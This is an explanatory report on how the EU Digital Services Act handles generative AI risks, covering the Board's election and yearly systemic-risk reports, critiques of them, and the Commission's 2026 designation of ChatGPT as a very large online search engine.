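The Commission's list shows no later step about generative AI for Google Search, YouTube, Snapchat or TikTok. Most entries give only a date and the type of step, so a wider request could have included a question about AI. The table gives the main steps after 14 March 2024, with Meta's December 2026 findings added.

| Service | Main later steps | Steps that concern generative AI |
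|---|---|---|
| Bing | Binding request, May 2024; request, September 2025 | Binding request, May 2024 |
| Google Search | Requests, September and October 2025 | None shown |
| YouTube | Requests, October 2024 and October 2025 | None shown |
| Snapchat | Requests, October 2024 and October 2025; formal proceedings, March 2026 | None shown |
| TikTok | Formal proceedings, April and December 2024; commitments accepted, August 2024 and December 2025; five sets of preliminary findings, May 2025 to November 2026 | None shown |
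| Facebook and Instagram | Formal proceedings, April and May 2024; preliminary findings, October 2025, April 2026, July 2026 (one of the two services) and December 2026 | AI-made impersonations, as an example in the December 2026 findings |
| X | Request, May 2024; preliminary findings, July 2024; binding request, January 2025; fine, December 2025; Grok investigation, January 2026; action plan accepted, July 2026 | Request, May 2024; Grok investigation, January 2026 |

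TikTok has the longest record of the eight. In its latest preliminary findings on the service, from 6 November 2026, the European Commission says it believes TikTok's recommender system draws users into harmful "rabbit holes" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

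## What has the Board reported about generative AI, and are chatbots now covered?

### The report on the 2024 elections

On 29 July 2024, seven weeks after the European Parliament elections, the Board published a report on how regulators and companies had prepared for them. Most of it describes the election guidelines, the stress test, meetings with the platforms, enforcement steps and the work of fact-checkers. According to the European Commission's 2024 announcement of the report, the Board judged the preparations a success because nobody had identified a major or systemic disinformation incident that disrupted the vote.

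The announcement contains no finding about AI-made content. The Board based its general conclusion at least partly on evidence from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers. Brussels Signal's *No evidence of major disinformation incidents during EU elections, Commission admits* (2024) quotes the Board's statement that EDMO "did not detect any major disinformation incident during the elections", although misinformation had increased beforehand. EDMO had monitored online information for months with help from fact-checkers across Europe, according to its *Final Report Task Force on the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024).

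This evidence is too weak to support the Board's conclusion. An election can pass without major incidents because the preparations worked, or because nobody tried anything serious. Fact-checkers also look mostly at claims that circulate in public, so they could have caught a viral deepfake but would probably have missed a chatbot's wrong answers, which only one user sees.

Other researchers did find AI content in the campaigns. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (2024) describes no widespread use of generative AI in the votes it covers, and most of its examples were synthetic images. Far-right parties in France, Germany and Italy were among the most consistent users, and they did not label the images although they had promised to. The true amount is unknown because even the platforms struggle to recognise AI content. AI Forensics studied French parties' websites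 and social media accounts in May and June 2024. In a summary on disinfocode.eu, the website of the EU's code on disinformation, it complained that neither the parties nor the platforms adequately disclosed AI images. Both organisations describe poor labelling, a less dramatic problem than the last-minute deepfake that Commission officials had feared in March.

The Board also recommended making the disinformation code, which was then voluntary, a formal code under the Act, as Kroet (2024) reported in *Disinformation code needs formal place under DSA, regulators say*. The change took effect in July 2025.

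### The first yearly report

The Board published its first yearly report on systemic risks on 18 November 2025. It covers the year from 17 February 2024, which includes the Commission's requests and the European elections. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Board for Digital Services and European Commission released First report* (2025), the Board and the Commission compiled the report from the companies' published risk assessments, independent audits, the Act's public database of moderation decisions, outside studies and submissions from civil society groups.

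The official announcement, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* reproduces, names the impact of generative AI among the key findings. Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms* (2025) gives the details:

- AI content can imitate authoritative sources of information.
- Chatbots can answer questions about elections wrongly, for instance by giving the wrong date.
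- AI content can add to polarisation when algorithms make it go viral.
- People can use AI tools to turn any picture of a child into sexual abuse material.
- Minors can become emotionally dependent on chatbots.

Emotional dependency was not among the three examples the Commission gave in March 2024, although its questions covered minors and mental well-being. It is also a different kind of risk, because a chatbot can encourage dependency without saying anything false or producing anything illegal.

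Creatives Unite lists general measures, such as information panels about elections, media literacy campaigns and labels on fact-checked posts. The first report also discusses AI as a tool for moderators. The Board concluded that AI in content moderation "may both represent a risk factor and a mitigation measure" (quoted in Scott, 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*). According to Scott, the discussion of AI centred on recommender systems, so the report may have covered generative AI less than the announcement suggests.

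### The second yearly report

The Board adopted its second report at a meeting in Brussels on 1 July 2026, according to a notice from the Slovenian regulator, *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (AKOS, 2026). The report (European Board for Digital Services, 2026) covers the year to 16 February 2026 and draws on the published reports of 23 platforms and two search engines. In March 2026, 33 organisations also submitted evidence. The Board included some risks that the companies had not identified, but only if several independent experts had confirmed them.

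Under that policy, the Board's discussion of elections attributes the warning that chatbots may spread false information only to civil society groups, not to the companies. One of these groups, Democracy Reporting International, told the Board that several chatbots had answered basic questions with wrong or invented information about candidates, parties, voting procedures and who may vote. None of the chatbots consistently sent users to official sources. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had found much the same problems in Bing's chatbot in 2023.

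The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), an association of fact-checking organisations, also submitted evidence. Its *Recurrent and prominent systemic risks in the EU* (2026) treats chatbots and AI overviews (the AI-written summaries in search results) as a separate risk factor.

AI appears as a risk factor in 12 of the report's 16 sections on particular risks. The harms include fake product reviews, scams that use imitations of celebrities, unproven medical treatments and copies of artists' work. Some warnings come from the companies. Google, for example, wrote in its 2025 risk assessment that offenders could use generative AI to get instructions for abusing children or help with grooming them.

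The reporting year also includes the weeks when Grok altered photographs of women and children on X. The Board notes that sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, spread widely on some of the largest services, but it does not name Grok. X had left Grok out of its risk reports, so the companies' reports alone would have given a poor picture of this risk.

The second report contains several measures aimed directly at generative AI. Companies told the Board that they:

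- label or watermark AI content, and attach data about its origin under a shared technical standard called C2PA;
- ban AI imitations of real people made without their permission;
- block prohibited requests to chatbots;
- have testers attack their AI systems to find weaknesses;
- let famous people opt in to protection against the use of their likeness in AI content;
- make it easier to have sexualised deepfakes removed from search results.

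The table compares the two yearly reports with the three risks the Commission named in March 2024.

| Risk named in March 2024 | First report, November 2025 | Second report, July 2026 | Measures in the second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Wrong answers about elections | False information about elections; health misinformation from built-in AI features | None specifically for the accuracy of chatbot answers |
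| Viral deepfakes | AI-made sexual abuse material; imitation of authoritative sources | Sexual deepfakes; impersonation in scams and politics | Labels, watermarks, origin data, bans on imitation, removal from search |
| Automated manipulation | Coordinated fake accounts, with generative AI as an aggravating factor | Large numbers of realistic fake reviews; realistic fakes meant to influence public debate | Detection of fake reviews; data sharing between platforms about coordinated accounts |

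The second report lists no measures on accuracy. This is striking, but it does not prove that companies do nothing, because the Board tells readers to add the measures in the second report to those in the first. Search engines reported prioritizing official information when users search for election terms, which may improve a list of links without correcting the chatbot's answer. The Commission's 2024 guidelines recommended that companies measure how accurate their AI systems are on elections. The Board mentions those guidelines in the second report but does not evaluate whether companies follow them.

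The second report is easier to use in other respects, because the Board now groups many of the measures by type of service. Readers can compare what search engines do with what shops or social networks do. The Board also pays more attention to AI tools built into platforms. Save the Children Denmark warned that children may now encounter such tools without looking for them, because platforms include them by default.

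### Whether the reports judge anything

Mark Scott, a contributing editor at the news site Tech Policy Press, saw little independent judgment in the first report. In his reading, the regulators were "merely recapping" what companies and outside groups had already said in public, and they still depended on companies to point out problems more than two years after the Act came into force. Scott also saw a political purpose in the report, in which the regulators repeatedly presented the Act as a protection for free speech while the US government was accusing the EU of censorship.

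Watolla (2026) reached a similar verdict in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, a study for the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. Apart from a few quoted examples, a reader of the first report cannot tell which source supports which claim. The Board summarises the companies' findings without working out which risks are most common or how they differ between countries. It lists measures but does not judge whether they are reasonable, proportionate or effective, the three standards that Article 35 sets.

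Watolla also shows that a summary is not enough, because the services rate the severity of risks differently. Snapchat uses three levels, Pinterest four and X five, while Google uses no such scale. A "medium" risk on one service may therefore be more or less serious than a "medium" on another. The Board is well placed to make these ratings comparable, since it has all the reports and the expertise of the national regulators.

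The Board states that its first report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", meaning that the report does not survey harm that has already happened. Watolla misreads this statement and criticises the Board for covering only such harm. The Board repeats the statement in its second report and explains there that a risk of harm is different from harm itself.

In the second report, the Board does not reply directly to either critic. The annex lists Scott's article among the sources considered, but not Watolla's study, which had appeared in April. The Board concedes part of the argument. It warns that a measure may be common because it is cheap or easy, and that a company may describe a measure that does not work in practice. It gives the example of tools that let users limit their screen time.

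The Board again declines to call any measure "best" or even "good" practice, although Article 35(2) requires the yearly report to include best practices. The 2025 announcement had said that later editions would expand on them as more data became available. The Board explains that the Act is still at an early stage and that it plans to draw on enforcement decisions and researchers' findings. It may also be cautious because the Commission has open cases against several of the companies, and one of them could use the Board's praise for a measure in its defence.

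Most of Watolla's criticism therefore applies to the second report too. The Board still attributes most claims to "some providers" or "some CSOs" (civil society organisations) without naming them. It says that chatbots may misinform voters, but not how often, on which services, or whether the problem has grown since 2024.

Weak source material partly limits what the Board can report. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, compares the first two sets of published risk reports. It finds no "substantive evolution" in how companies handled risks to elections and public debate in the second set, published in November 2025. The Board could do more with better evidence, but it could also compare and question the evidence it already has.

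### The designation of ChatGPT

The March 2024 requests went only to designated services, so they did not cover ChatGPT, OpenAI's stand-alone chatbot. The Act did not require OpenAI to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks, no matter how many people asked it about elections.

The Commission narrowed this gap on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI had declared that ChatGPT reached at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine of AWO, an agency that advises organisations on technology policy, note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold for designation.

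The Commission's choice of category follows from the Act's definitions. An online platform stores what its users upload and spreads it to the public, so a chatbot that answers one person at a time fits that definition poorly. Article 3(j) defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject. The results can be in any format, so a written answer can count as well as a list of links.

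Vermeulen and Lemoine had argued for this approach in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web. OpenAI has since built search fully into the product, and users can make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine. Since 2024, the Commission and OpenAI have treated ChatGPT as subject to the Act's general rules for search engines, and the designation adds the strictest duties.

From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks and undergo audits, as the eight services do. It must also publish compliance reports and give approved researchers access to data for studies of systemic risk. OpenAI had recently announced that it would bring advertisements to ChatGPT across Europe, and it must keep a public archive of them.

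Data access may be the most useful of these duties for outsiders. AlgorithmWatch is already using it to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. Researchers could ask OpenAI for data to study how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources.

The public may have to wait longer for OpenAI's risk assessment. The first large services' duties began in August 2023, and they published their first assessments about fifteen months later, in late 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's would appear in spring 2028. Since the Board relies on published assessments, its yearly reports may contain little from OpenAI until then.

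### Whether ordinary chat is covered

The 159.1 million figure counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function. Most people mainly use ChatGPT as a chat service, in which the model often answers without searching the web. The Commission therefore calls it a "hybrid service", according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT when an election takes place. If it looks up current web pages, the answer comes from the search function and the new duties clearly apply. If it answers only from its training data, they may not apply. The user sees the same chat window either way and may not notice the difference.

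The designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this with Snapchat, where the Commission designated the social network but not the messaging service. OpenAI could use the comparison to argue that ordinary chat, like private messages on Snapchat, lies outside the designated part.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function as a "related system" under Article 34. Vergnolle relies on the same phrase in the dispute over Grok, so a Commission decision in that case could offer the first guidance. The argument is somewhat more awkward for ChatGPT because chat is its main product, whereas Grok is an addition to a social network. It seems odd to treat the main product as a system related to its own search function, but the Act does not say that a related system must be the smaller part.

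Even if this argument fails, Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the risk assessment to cover more than search. The way OpenAI trains and designs its model affects the quality of its web search answers, so OpenAI could hardly assess the risk of false election information in search without examining the model. Any improvement to the model could also make ordinary chat more accurate.

This fallback would work less well for harms that arise in conversation. A teenager can become dependent on a chatbot over months without asking it to search the web. The Board's first report included this risk, but if ordinary chat falls outside the designation, OpenAI might not have to assess it.

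The designation also covers only one chatbot. A competitor with its own website or app takes on the strictest duties only if the Commission designates it too. To be designated as a search engine, it would need to offer web search and have enough users to reach the threshold.
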